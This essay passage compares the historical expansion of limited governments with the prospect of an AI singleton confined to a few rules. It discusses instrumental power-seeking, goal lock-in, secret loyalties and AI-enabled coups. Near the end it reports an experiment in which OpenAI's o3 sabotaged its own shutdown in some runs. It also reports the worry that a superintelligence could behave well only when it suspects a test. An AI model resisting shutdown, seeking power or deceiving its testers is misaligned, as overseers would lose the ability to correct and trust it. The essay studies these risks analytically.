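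The Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) shows how far the new reasoning could go. To keep wheat prices up, the government had limited Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, harvested 239 bushels too many and owed a penalty of $117.11. The penalty applied even to wheat he fed to his own animals. The justices reasoned that a farmer who grows his own feed does not buy any, and that many farmers doing the same would lower the price Congress was trying to support. Congress could therefore regulate a purely local activity if all instances of it across the country, taken together, had a substantial effect on trade between states.

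A world authority's judges could reason the same way about weapons. One chemistry laboratory adds little to the danger of chemical war, but all the world's laboratories together add a great deal.

Some of the growth came openly, by amendment. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and in 1913 the states ratified an amendment that allowed one. Brutus had expected the central government to take power from the states, but in this case the states agreed to give it. The first rates ran from 1 to 7 per cent, and few people earned enough to pay. According to figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), individual income taxes raised just over half of all federal revenue in 2025.

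The retreat came in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A student in San Antonio had brought a handgun to school, and federal prosecutors had charged him under a law that banned guns near schools. The government argued that guns in schools affect trade between states. The justices rejected this argument by five votes to four, saying that such reasoning would give Congress a general power to police everything. They struck down the law, the first time since 1936 that the Court had done so because a law went beyond the commerce power.

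The decision restrained Congress only slightly. Academy 4SC's *United States v. Lopez* describes how Congress passed the law again in 1996, limiting it to guns that had moved in interstate commerce, as most guns have. In 2005 the justices relied on *Wickard* to let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use. Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez* mentions two later cases that followed the 1995 decision. In one, in 2012, a majority held that the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance, but the Court upheld the requirement anyway, as a tax. When an authority has several broad powers, limiting one may just lead it to use another.

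### Crises and the ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs offered a different explanation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or a depression, people accept measures they would otherwise reject. When the crisis ends, the government shrinks, but not to its former size, because some of the new agencies have found supporters, courts have approved new powers and the public has got used to them. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still deduct it.

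US federal spending as a share of GDP offers a rough test of whether a limited authority stays limited. Senator Ron Johnson's *Federal spending as a percent of GDP*, a table compiled from official budget data and historians' estimates of GDP, puts it at 2.1 per cent in 1910. The Congressional Budget Office puts it at 23.1 per cent in 2025, and the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts it at 22.9 per cent in 2026. The table below combines Johnson's figures for the First World War with the yearly figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* (2025).

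| Crisis | Before | Peak | Low point afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1.4% (1916) | 23.6% (1919) | 3.0% (1927) |
| Great Depression | 3.0% (1929) | 9.8% (1934) | 7.8% (1938) |
| Second World War | 9.2% (1940) | 40.7% (1944) | 10.8% (1948) |
| Korean War | 14.2% (1950) | 19.6% (1953) | 15.7% (1956) |
| Financial crisis | 18.9% (2007) | 24.3% (2009) | 19.9% (2018) |
| Covid-19 pandemic | 20.6% (2019) | 30.7% (2020) | 22.1% (2023) |

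After all six crises, spending as a percentage of the economy settled above its earlier level, as Higgs's theory predicts. Most of the increases were small. The Depression's was larger, but partly because the American economy shrank from about $104 billion in 1929 to $56 billion in 1933, which would have raised the percentage even if spending had not risen. The percentage can also fall for years, as it did from 21.5 in 1991 to 17.5 in 2000, as the Cold War ended and the economy boomed.

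The pattern of federal spending also fits the theory poorly. Social Security and the main health programmes took 11.2 per cent of GDP in 2025, nearly half of all federal spending, while defence took 2.9 per cent. Congress created Social Security in the Depression, which fits the theory, but it created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, a prosperous year, because old people and poor people needed doctors and most voters approved.

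Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, tested the idea more widely. They scored six federations (the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Germany and India) every ten years from their founding to 2010, on a scale from 1, where the central government alone controls a subject, to 7, where the member units do. Five of the six became more centralised. In the United States, 89 per cent of the changes in lawmaking power were towards the centre, and in Australia and Switzerland all of them were. Wars and economic crises explained less than most scholars had expected. Many centralising changes happened outside wars and crises, and governments sometimes reversed wartime changes afterwards. More than three-quarters of the changes in lawmaking power moved a subject by only one point on the scale.

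Their results suggest that careful drafting would do little to hold a world authority to its mandate. Constitutions that reserved all unlisted powers to the member units did no better than others at preventing centralisation. Requiring a referendum for every constitutional amendment, as Switzerland and Australia do, did not help on the whole either. Institutional design affected how centralisation happened but had little effect on its direction or extent. It mattered more what judges wanted, what citizens expected of government, and whether citizens identified with the federation or with their own part of it.

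A second study, *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/centralization in federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2023), looked at federations that had switched between democracy and authoritarian rule. Centralisation was again the main long-term trend, with Pakistan a notable exception, and authoritarian governments were not always the ones that centralised.

### The European Union's small budget

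The European Union has grown differently, in its powers more than in its budget. Six countries began by pooling their coal and steel industries in the 1950s. The Union now makes law on trade, competition, farming, the environment and much else, and most of its members share a currency. Yet its budget has stayed near 1 per cent of its members' national income for decades.

Brutus would have recognized the legal methods by which European authority grew. In 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law overrides national law, although the treaties contained no such rule. The 1957 treaty that created the common market let the member governments, if they all agreed, act beyond the powers it listed when its aims required it. In the 1970s they used this clause to pass environmental laws, although no European treaty mentioned protecting the environment until the 1980s.

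Money has been much harder to get. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Budget debate* explains that raising the EU budget above its ceiling, then 1.20 per cent of national income, required a unanimous decision by the governments and ratification in every member state. A European tax would have needed a new treaty. Any member government can therefore block an increase, and each has a reason to, because it would have to help pay for it.

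The European Union's small budget has not limited its scope, because making rules costs it little. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone pointed out in the 1990s that when the Union sets a standard for car exhausts, carmakers and national inspectors bear the costs. A world authority might similarly come to govern many things even if its founders kept its budget tiny.

Even the limit on money has loosened a little, in what looks like Higgs's ratchet on a very small scale. In 2020 the members agreed to borrow up to €750 billion jointly to recover from the pandemic and described this as a one-off. In 2025 they agreed to borrow up to €150 billion more, to lend to one another for weapons. That July the European Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, or 1.26 per cent of national income (statement reproduced in Portugal Global's *An ambitious budget for a stronger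 Europe*). Part of the increase would repay the pandemic debt.

Since 1993 the Union has also had a rule of subsidiarity, the principle that Cabrera relies on. Outside the fields where it alone may legislate, the Union may act only if the members cannot achieve the same aim well enough themselves. In the rule's first thirty years, the Court of Justice struck down no law for breaking it. Since 2009, a third of national parliaments have been able to make the Commission reconsider a proposal. They did so three times in the first decade, and the Commission withdrew one of the three proposals.

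The European Court of Justice enforced a limit in 2000, when it struck down a European Union ban on tobacco advertising because the Union had no general power over public health. The Union passed a narrower ban in 2003, and the court upheld it. Similarly, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995, Congress passed a narrower version in 1996, and federal appeals courts upheld it.

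Britain left the European Union peacefully in 2020 and freed itself from European legislation, but its exit did not reduce the Union's scope. It may even have helped the Union expand, because it removed one of the governments most likely to object to joint borrowing, which the remaining members agreed to less than six months later.

### The Security Council and "threats to the peace"

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter otherwise forbids the United Nations to interfere in matters essentially within a country's own jurisdiction. It doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council decides for itself whether one exists.

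During the Cold War, American and Soviet vetoes kept the Security Council from deciding much. Before 1990 it imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia and South Africa. After that its members agreed more often, and they applied the phrase "threat to the peace" much more widely. In 1992 they found that the suffering in Somalia's civil war was itself such a threat, and authorised an American-led force to get food to the starving. In 1993 they set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, although the Charter does not mention such courts. In 1994 they authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president, and in 2014 they called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to the peace.

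All these decisions concerned particular emergencies. Resolution 1373, which the Council passed seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, was more like a statute. It required every country to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money, with no time limit and no definition of terrorism. Many of its provisions came from a treaty that only four countries had ratified by then. In 2004, the Council passed Resolution 1540, which required every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It set up a committee for two years to follow this up and has kept renewing it, most recently until 2032.

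Few people would object to feeding Somalis or keeping anthrax from terrorists, and the Council's members could fairly say that the world had changed since 1945. But the Council's example is more relevant to a minimal authority than the American one, because Madison's government had several broad powers from the start, while the Council had roughly the single task that Wendt or Clark and Sohn would assign to a world state. A task such as "keep the peace" can expand to cover famine, disease and criminal law, since each may contribute to a war. A rule against possessing separated plutonium would be harder to expand, although implied powers could still extend it to mines and laboratories.

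The Council's scope has grown much faster than its capacity. It has no army, and any of its five permanent members can stop it with a veto, as Russia did in 2022 when the Council tried to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Courts outside the United Nations have restrained it too. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European law that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had no chance to answer the accusations. The court could do this because Europe's governments, not the Council, controlled Kadi's bank accounts. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to hear complaints like his.

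### Who wants a larger mandate?

Brutus blamed people in office, and in 1971 the economist William Niskanen developed this suspicion into a theory, arguing that officials seek bigger budgets because these bring them pay, rank and influence. For example, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*, members of the European Parliament asked for 10 per cent more than the Commission had proposed for 2028 to 2034, calling this the least the Union needed and citing war, weak competitiveness and climate change. But European officials have wanted more money for decades and have seldom got much, because those who would have to pay could refuse.

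The people under an authority often want its powers to grow as much as its officials do. The law that penalised Filburn for exceeding his wheat quota required a vote of wheat farmers, and a third of them could have blocked the quota. In 1941, 81 per cent of those voting supported it. American farmers in the programme were getting about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents.

A world authority with a few rules would face similar requests, and some would be hard to refuse. If it had the world's only army and a government began to massacre a minority, the victims would ask for its help and much of the world would support them. Its founders might have deliberately left massacres off the list to keep the authority limited. Refusing would then mean letting people die to uphold a constitutional principle, and officials who gave in would not be acting out of greed or a desire for power.

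### Bodies that stayed narrow, and one that was too weak

Some international bodies have kept to one subject for more than a century. In 1874, twenty-two countries founded what is now the Universal Postal Union, so that a letter could cross several borders with stamps from one country. It now has 192 members and still deals with the post. The commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine dates from the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

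These bodies stayed narrow partly because there was little reason to fight over them and they could not make anyone obey. Their members could also threaten to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would quit the postal union because the union's rates made it very cheap to send small parcels from China to American customers. The members changed the rates in 2019, and the United States stayed.

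A mandate also stays limited only if its subject does not change. A telegraph union that twenty countries founded in 1865 now helps to allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits, because the technology changed and somebody had to coordinate its use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could originally say whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In 2018, after the attacks in Syria, its members voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame. This was a modest extension of an inspectorate's job, but it passed over the objections of Russia and other members.

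The League of Nations had the opposite problem. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League's members restricted trade with Italy but left out oil, the import Italy needed most. They lifted the sanctions the next summer, after Italy had won. Japan and Germany had already left the League. Meanwhile, the League's staff did more and more useful work on disease, refugees and the drug trade, so even this very weak authority expanded in areas where nobody objected.

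The League of Nations' failure also led to a stronger organization. The founders of the United Nations gave the Security Council the power to bind every member, which the League had lacked, just as the Philadelphia convention had given the American states a stronger central government. If a minimal authority proved too weak for its job, people might replace it after a disaster with one that had more power and a longer list of rules.

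### How much the record proves

These few cases are not a random sample. Historians write about institutions that became important, and those are mostly institutions that grew. A representative sample would include hundreds of fisheries commissions and river authorities that have never done anything but manage fisheries or rivers.

Public spending has also grown in France, a unitary state with no list of central powers to evade, from about 17 per cent of GDP before the First World War to about 57 per cent today. People in rich countries came to want pensions, hospitals and schools from their governments, federal or not. The growth of American federal spending therefore doesn't by itself show that Madison's limits failed. A better measure is the federal share of all American government spending, which rose from about a third in 1902 to roughly three-fifths now. Together with the findings of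 Dardanelli and colleagues, this rise suggests that central governments in federations usually gain power relative to their members. Much of what they gained was in welfare, health and farm policy, which a minimal authority would have no tax revenue to fund.

The evidence seems good enough to expect an authority with broad powers and its own income to grow, but too thin to say how fast. Much depends on which existing checks would still work.

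A world authority would have no foreign rivals. Rivals have acted as a check on governments, but wars with them also produced the largest jumps in the table. Without rivals, a world authority would lose that check and also, as Deudney argues, an excuse for growing.

The power to withhold money, which has worked best in Europe, could survive if the authority depended on its members' contributions, but not if it earned its own income from a business. The Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plan would have sold electricity, so it might not have needed any tax money.

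Courts could survive too, and judges without soldiers can still make a very powerful government return money. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes that in 2026 the American government was refunding tariffs because the Supreme Court had ordered it to. But over the long run, American and European judges have widened their governments' powers at least as often as they have narrowed them. The court that helped Kadi was also outside the organisation it restrained. National courts could protect a victim of a world authority in the same way, but only while their governments dared to back them.

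The best reason to hope that a world authority would stay limited may be that its member countries would probably keep the loyalty of their citizens. Canada began as a fairly centralised federation, and its central government commands the country's only army. Yet it is the only federation in the 2019 study that became less centralised, largely because its provinces are few and mostly large, and many people, above all in Quebec, identify strongly with them. Most people feel far more attached to their country than to humankind, so a world authority that tried to run their schools would meet similar resistance. But Quebec could also threaten to leave. It held referendums on independence in 1980 and 1995, the second of which failed by about one percentage point, and Ottawa had to take the possibility seriously. Members could not leave a world authority whose ban has to apply everywhere.

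## Could an AI singleton keep to a few rules?

Limited governments tend to grow because officials seek larger budgets, judges read short clauses broadly, and the public asks for more. A machine might escape some of these pressures. When Bostrom introduced the singleton in 2005, he imagined a superintelligent machine that would guarantee security, or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government, while people hardly noticed it in daily life. He warned against assuming that every singleton shares the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as a tendency to micromanage and to expand their own powers.

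Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines outthought people. In an endnote to the fifth chapter, he mentions a singleton that strictly limits its own use of power, for example by enforcing only certain international treaty rules or only libertarian principles. To people living under it, it might seem more like an extra law of nature than a despot. LessWrong similarly describes a singleton that lets very different societies exist within strict limits.

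Bostrom's remarks show only that a minimal AI singleton is conceivable. He gives no design for one, and he says in the endnote that it is an empirical question how likely any kind of singleton is to arise.

### What a machine would lack

One reason for optimism is that a machine has no salary, career or pension, so it lacks the personal motives that lead officials to ask for a bigger budget. If its rules covered only weapons, and farmers asked it to support the price of wheat, it would have no votes to win by agreeing.

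But human weaknesses also limit the use of power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers why a group with an overwhelming advantage might not use it to take over the world. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and governments are similarly cautious with their territory. Many people follow rules or play a role without calculating what they could gain. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could later exclude the remaining 25, and so on. Each of the original 100 therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

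A single machine need not have this caution, and it would have no colleagues to fear. Even without a bureaucrat's ambition, it could do far more than any bureaucrat would dare if its goals required it. Much therefore depends on what its goals are and whether they would stay the same.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine guardian in more detail. He argued that as technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to stop them. He also thought that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman machine that would reliably respect human values. He therefore suggested an "AI Nanny" to keep the world safe while people worked on that problem. He called it only mildly superhuman, but by this he meant roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes.

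The Nanny would be connected to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots. Its goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

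The Nanny would not be a minimal authority. It would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of food, water, housing and computers, which would involve it in most of medicine and the economy. Each added goal could require it to ban more technologies, because it would have to prevent any that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals. It would have to ban fewer if its only other goal were to prevent nuclear war.

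The limit based on majority opinion is also weaker than it looks. It would protect most people from the Nanny, but might not protect a small religious group that most people disliked. The Nanny would also have to judge what people would think if they knew what it planned, and they could correct its judgement only if it told them its plans.

Ending the Nanny's rule on time would be difficult too. For almost two centuries, it would have to stop people from building an AI that could overpower it, and then it would have to hand over power to one. Somebody would have to choose which project to permit. Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen after the 200 years, and that this is the point, since people would have had time to decide. But the handover would transfer power to a stronger singleton instead of returning it to people. In his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny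 to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a Nanny that would hold back runaway machine intelligence forever.

Rome had some success with time limits on emergency power. For about three centuries, Romans appointed dictators for up to six months in a crisis, and the dictators gave up the office. Then Sulla took it without a time limit, and Julius Caesar took it for life. Goertzel would say that a machine need not follow Caesar's example. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. This is a fair reply if the builders have given the machine the goals they intended, but he admits that they might not. The Nanny could misread its goals, including the instruction to be open-minded about misreading them, and he thinks people should see how it behaves before they give it much power.

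LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks it is much harder to build a machine that keeps its goals while radically redesigning itself than to build a Nanny. He is probably right that leaving out the redesign removes one very hard problem. But the builders would still have to state their goals correctly and check that the machine had adopted them, and a short list of rules does not make the checking much easier.

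### Could its goals stay the same?

If people did succeed in giving a machine the right goals, it might keep them for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build an institution that could faithfully pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One of its examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

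The argument begins with the fact that written laws record only a little of what their drafters thought. Nobody can ask Madison whether the Constitution lets Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grows. A digital mind that understood the purpose of a law could be available to answer such questions centuries later. Its computers could also correct one another's errors. Suppose there are three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point between checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that two or more copies are wrong at that point is about three in a trillion. Keeping the copies on different continents would protect the file from local disasters.

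According to the argument, past governments depended on soldiers and officials who could grow old, change their minds or desert. AI systems that shared the institution's goals could do the same work without ageing. If the institution also had overwhelming military and economic power, it could stop anyone from building a rival, so the usual causes of a government's fall, such as invasion and rebellion, would no longer threaten it.

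An AI system might still change its values as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting systems often from a tested copy and having other systems supervise them. The institution could refer hard cases to several fresh copies of an original judge, present the evidence to each in a different order, and then let them compare their conclusions. If five judges vote, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But copies of one mind are likely to share its blind spots, so all five could make the same mistake.

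Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their claims about memory and defence, but less sure that people could give AI systems the right goals or prevent those goals from drifting. They argue that lock-in requires solving only a simpler version of this problem. The AI would not need to be smarter than people, and an institution that could ban competing systems could use slow and expensive safety methods. A machine that enforced a weapons ban would not have to judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stopped flagrant violations and rarely interfered with normal life. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone will build it.

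Even if an AI singleton could keep its goals stable, that would not guarantee a small scope. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution trying to keep new ideas from changing its values could stop progress in philosophy, and that an extremely cautious one could halt all technological and social change. Such an institution would control every university and laboratory on Earth, even though its original goals had not changed.

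### Why a short list might need a lot of power

A machine might also expand its activities because more power would help it do its original job. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would have reasons to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. A machine built only to play chess, for example, could win more games if nobody switched it off, and might play better with more computers. Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence.

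Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to machines competing with others of similar power, while the Nanny would have no equals. But resources can be useful without competition. An authority with no rivals on Earth would still find more hidden weapons if it had more sensors.

Giving the machine a modest goal may not solve this. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to recount them. A machine enforcing a ban on weapons would have the same problem, because it could never be certain that nobody had hidden one. If its only goal were to reduce the risk of a hidden weapon, it would have reason to search another million homes even if that lowered the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

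Its builders could tell it to stop searching once the risk fell below 1 per cent, but it might need to search a great many homes to reach that level. They could also tell it to weigh security against privacy, but they would then have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given reduction in risk, which is one of the main things people argue about in politics.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the general argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goals rank the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that it must stay on to get its favourite. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99 per cent. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour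 keeps more options open for most possible goals. But developers do not choose a machine's goals at random from all the possible ones, and real machines do not behave optimally.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned how well the argument holds even for random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards actions that left less to chance, preserved its desires and gave it more choices later. He did not find the other general tendencies that Bostrom predicted, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

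Gallow gives a good reason to doubt the claim that almost any superintelligent machine would try to take over the world. His criticism is less reassuring about a machine enforcer, because the enforcer's builders would already have given it supreme power and the task of making certain events as unlikely as possible, which mostly means leaving little to chance. The tendency to preserve its desires would help keep it from adding new goals, but could also lead it to resist anyone who tried to shorten its list of rules.

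### A rule against rival superintelligences

A singleton with only one rule would probably ban rivals, since by definition a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy. An AI singleton's most dangerous rival would be another superintelligence. The ban might be fairly easy to enforce at first and become much harder to enforce as computers got cheaper.

Suppose the computers needed to build a superintelligence cost $100 billion when the ban begins. Perhaps a dozen governments and companies could afford them. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the computers would cost $1 billion after twenty years and $10,000 after seventy, by which time the ban would affect anyone with $10,000 to spend. At the fastest rate in the estimates, they would cost less than $4,000 after thirty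 years. At the slowest, it would take about ninety years for the cost to fall to $10,000. Better software would shorten all these times, while physical limits on computing might lengthen them.

The enforcer could respond by watching everyone who owned a computer. It could also take over the factories that make advanced chips and ration their output, but it would then have to decide how many chips each hospital, film studio and laboratory could have. Or it could let people build better machines while improving itself fast enough to stay ahead. That would leave people freer, but the enforcer's capacity would keep growing. Goertzel's Nanny could not easily take this last course, because it is inhibited from rapidly increasing its intelligence, so it would have to hold everyone else back.

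Cheaper computers would also make surveillance cheaper. According to Finnveden and colleagues, hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell by a factor of 100, it would cost less than $900. High costs might keep an authority from watching everybody at first, but those costs would fall just as more people became able to break the rule.

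Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would have to watch everyone so closely. They think it would mainly need to control military power and stop people from escaping its reach, since settlers in space could build a rival. It might also need to control the spread of some ideas, though much less than human dictators do, because its AI guards would stay loyal whatever the public believed. Even on this milder view, enforcing a ban on rival machines would require controlling space travel, even though the ban might not mention it.

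The enforcer would also have to decide what counts as a rival superintelligence. Thousands of ordinary AI systems working together might outperform a single very intelligent one, and so might people who had used technology to improve their own brains. The enforcer might be overthrown if it read its rule too narrowly, whereas reading it too broadly would mostly harm other people. A human official in that position would probably choose the broad reading, and a machine built to prevent rivals would have the same reason to do so.

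New inventions would keep raising this problem. A list of the most dangerous weapons drawn up in 1950 would have included the atomic bomb but probably not a virus made from mail-order DNA. A machine that kept strictly to that list would allow such a virus. If its founders instead told it to prevent "weapons of mass destruction", the machine could block the virus, but it would then have to decide which other discoveries counted. The Security Council's power to deal with any "threat to the peace" grew in much the same way.

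### Who could change its instructions?

A machine that never reinterpreted its rules might still expand its powers if someone rewrote the rules. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) discuss a similar danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might not need anyone else's cooperation.

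Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, which might then pass it on to the later systems they help design. Or a few people could have sole access to the systems best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

They are mainly concerned with coups in a single country, but a minimal world machine would be even more tempting to seize. It could already overrule every government, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse an order. Anyone who gained control of its instructions could take over the world without fighting a war. Waltz's argument implies that a short original list of rules would do little to make such control less attractive.

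Carl Shulman pointed out in 2010 that a government might staff a whole army or police force with copies of one carefully tested digital mind, replacing each copy before its views could change. He noted that such a reliably loyal force could uphold a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a liberal constitution or an appalling dictatorship, depending on its orders.

To make coups harder, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with them, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several groups share access to the most powerful systems. The founders of a world machine could follow this advice by requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to its rules. That would help against a rogue engineer or president, but it would help less if all the bodies wanted the machine to do more, just as the members of a federation often want the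 federation to do more.

### The chances over a century

A simple model shows how the risk of expansion adds up. Suppose an authority is always either minimal or expanded. Each year, a minimal authority expands with probability *e*, and an expanded one returns to its original scope with probability *r*. If the authority is minimal this year with probability *m*, it is minimal next year with probability (1 − *e*) × *m* + *r* × (1 − *m*). In the long run this probability settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*), which is also the share of the time that the authority is minimal.

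The table gives some examples, with invented numbers.

| Yearly chance of expansion | Yearly chance of return | Minimal after 100 years if it began minimal | Minimal after 100 years if it began expanded | Long-run share of time minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 99% | 1% | 50% |

With the numbers in the top row, people can usually undo an expansion within a few decades, so how the authority began makes almost no difference after a century. If they can never undo one, then with a 1 per cent yearly risk of expansion, only about 37 per cent of initially minimal authorities would still be minimal after a century, and eventually none would be.

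In the bottom row, which represents lock-in, both chances are tiny, so the authority will almost certainly end the century as it began. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether its founders chose the right scope. They would have to choose at the start, with no experience of living under such a machine.

The yearly chance of expansion would probably not stay constant either. It might be highest in the first few years, when the machine's instructions are new and people are still fighting over who controls them. If the chance were 20 per cent over the first decade and 0.01 per cent in each later year, and authorities that expanded never became minimal again, about 79 per cent would still be minimal after a century. Nearly all the expansions would have happened in the first decade.

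### Fixed rules or amendable ones?

The founders would have to decide whether to let people amend the machine's rules. If people can amend them, they can also give the machine more to do, but otherwise nobody can correct a mistake. Suppose the founders ban all research on a certain family of viruses, and fifty years later doctors need that research to stop an epidemic. A machine with fixed rules would still enforce the ban.

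Founders might try to escape the dilemma by letting people remove rules but never add them. In the model, this would keep the chance of return fairly high and make expansion less likely. The founders would have to forbid partial repeals, because exempting one country from a weapons ban could make that country supreme. The bigger problem is that a new danger could arise that no existing rule covers. People would then have to deal with it themselves or set up another authority, and the AI might treat a strong authority as a rival.

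Each rule could also expire after, say, twenty years unless large majorities in every region renewed it. The machine's power would then shrink if people did nothing. But renewal can become a habit. The US Congress set expiry dates for sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 made fourteen of them permanent. A group of countries that wanted to rearm could also refuse to renew a ban that everyone else depended on.

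Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except a few kinds that its founders approved of, such as changes made by democratic vote. They point out that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let people vote to change it. But the people could not force it to obey the result. Voters would also need to form their opinions freely, which might be hard if the AI supplied most of their information.

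Researchers have also tried to design machines that do not resist correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues studied the case of an off switch. A machine that values running more than being switched off has a reason to keep people away from the switch, while one that values being off more has a reason to trick them into pressing it. They examined ways of making the two values equal. The machine would then have no reason to interfere with the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successors.

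Even if a machine accepted correction perfectly, whoever had the power to correct it could also use that power to widen its mandate. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. This could stop a president from using such agents in a coup, but lawmakers could still pass a law giving the machine new powers.

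The founders could also divide the work among several machines. One might search for violations, another judge whether they had occurred, and a third use force only when the second allowed it. This resembles Kant's separation of powers, but it would protect people only if the machines were independent. If the same company had trained all three, they might share a flaw or a secret loyalty. If different countries had built them, each country would have a reason to check the others' machines for tricks. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that rival powers might come to trust a treaty enforcer if they supervised its design together, but he adds that an enforcer strong enough to protect their vital interests would in effect be a singleton.

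None of these designs removes the dilemma, but some could make it less severe. A machine whose rules are easy to repeal and very hard to extend would be safer than one whose rules a single body could freely change. Its founders would still run the risk that a new danger catches the world unprepared, and they might reasonably decide that this risk was too great.

### Do AI systems stay within their limits?

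A 2025 experiment shows how an AI system may break a rule because the rule is unclear. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down if the computer began shutting down. In 7 runs out of 100, the model sabotaged the shutdown, apparently so that it could finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the task, and the sabotage stopped. This fix was possible only because people had noticed the problem and could try again, which nobody could do with a singleton already in power.

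The experiment is very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Its developers might use different training methods, so it wouldn't necessarily fail where a model like o3 did. Good behaviour by such models wouldn't settle the question either, because a superintelligence might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and it could probably recognise tests designed by people much less intelligent than itself. Finnveden and colleagues think that this problem is manageable if the testers are at least as capable as the system they are testing. Even then, they note, a system could wait for a signal that the testers couldn't fake. Real supremacy over the world might be such a signal, since testers can simulate it but can't grant it and then take it back.
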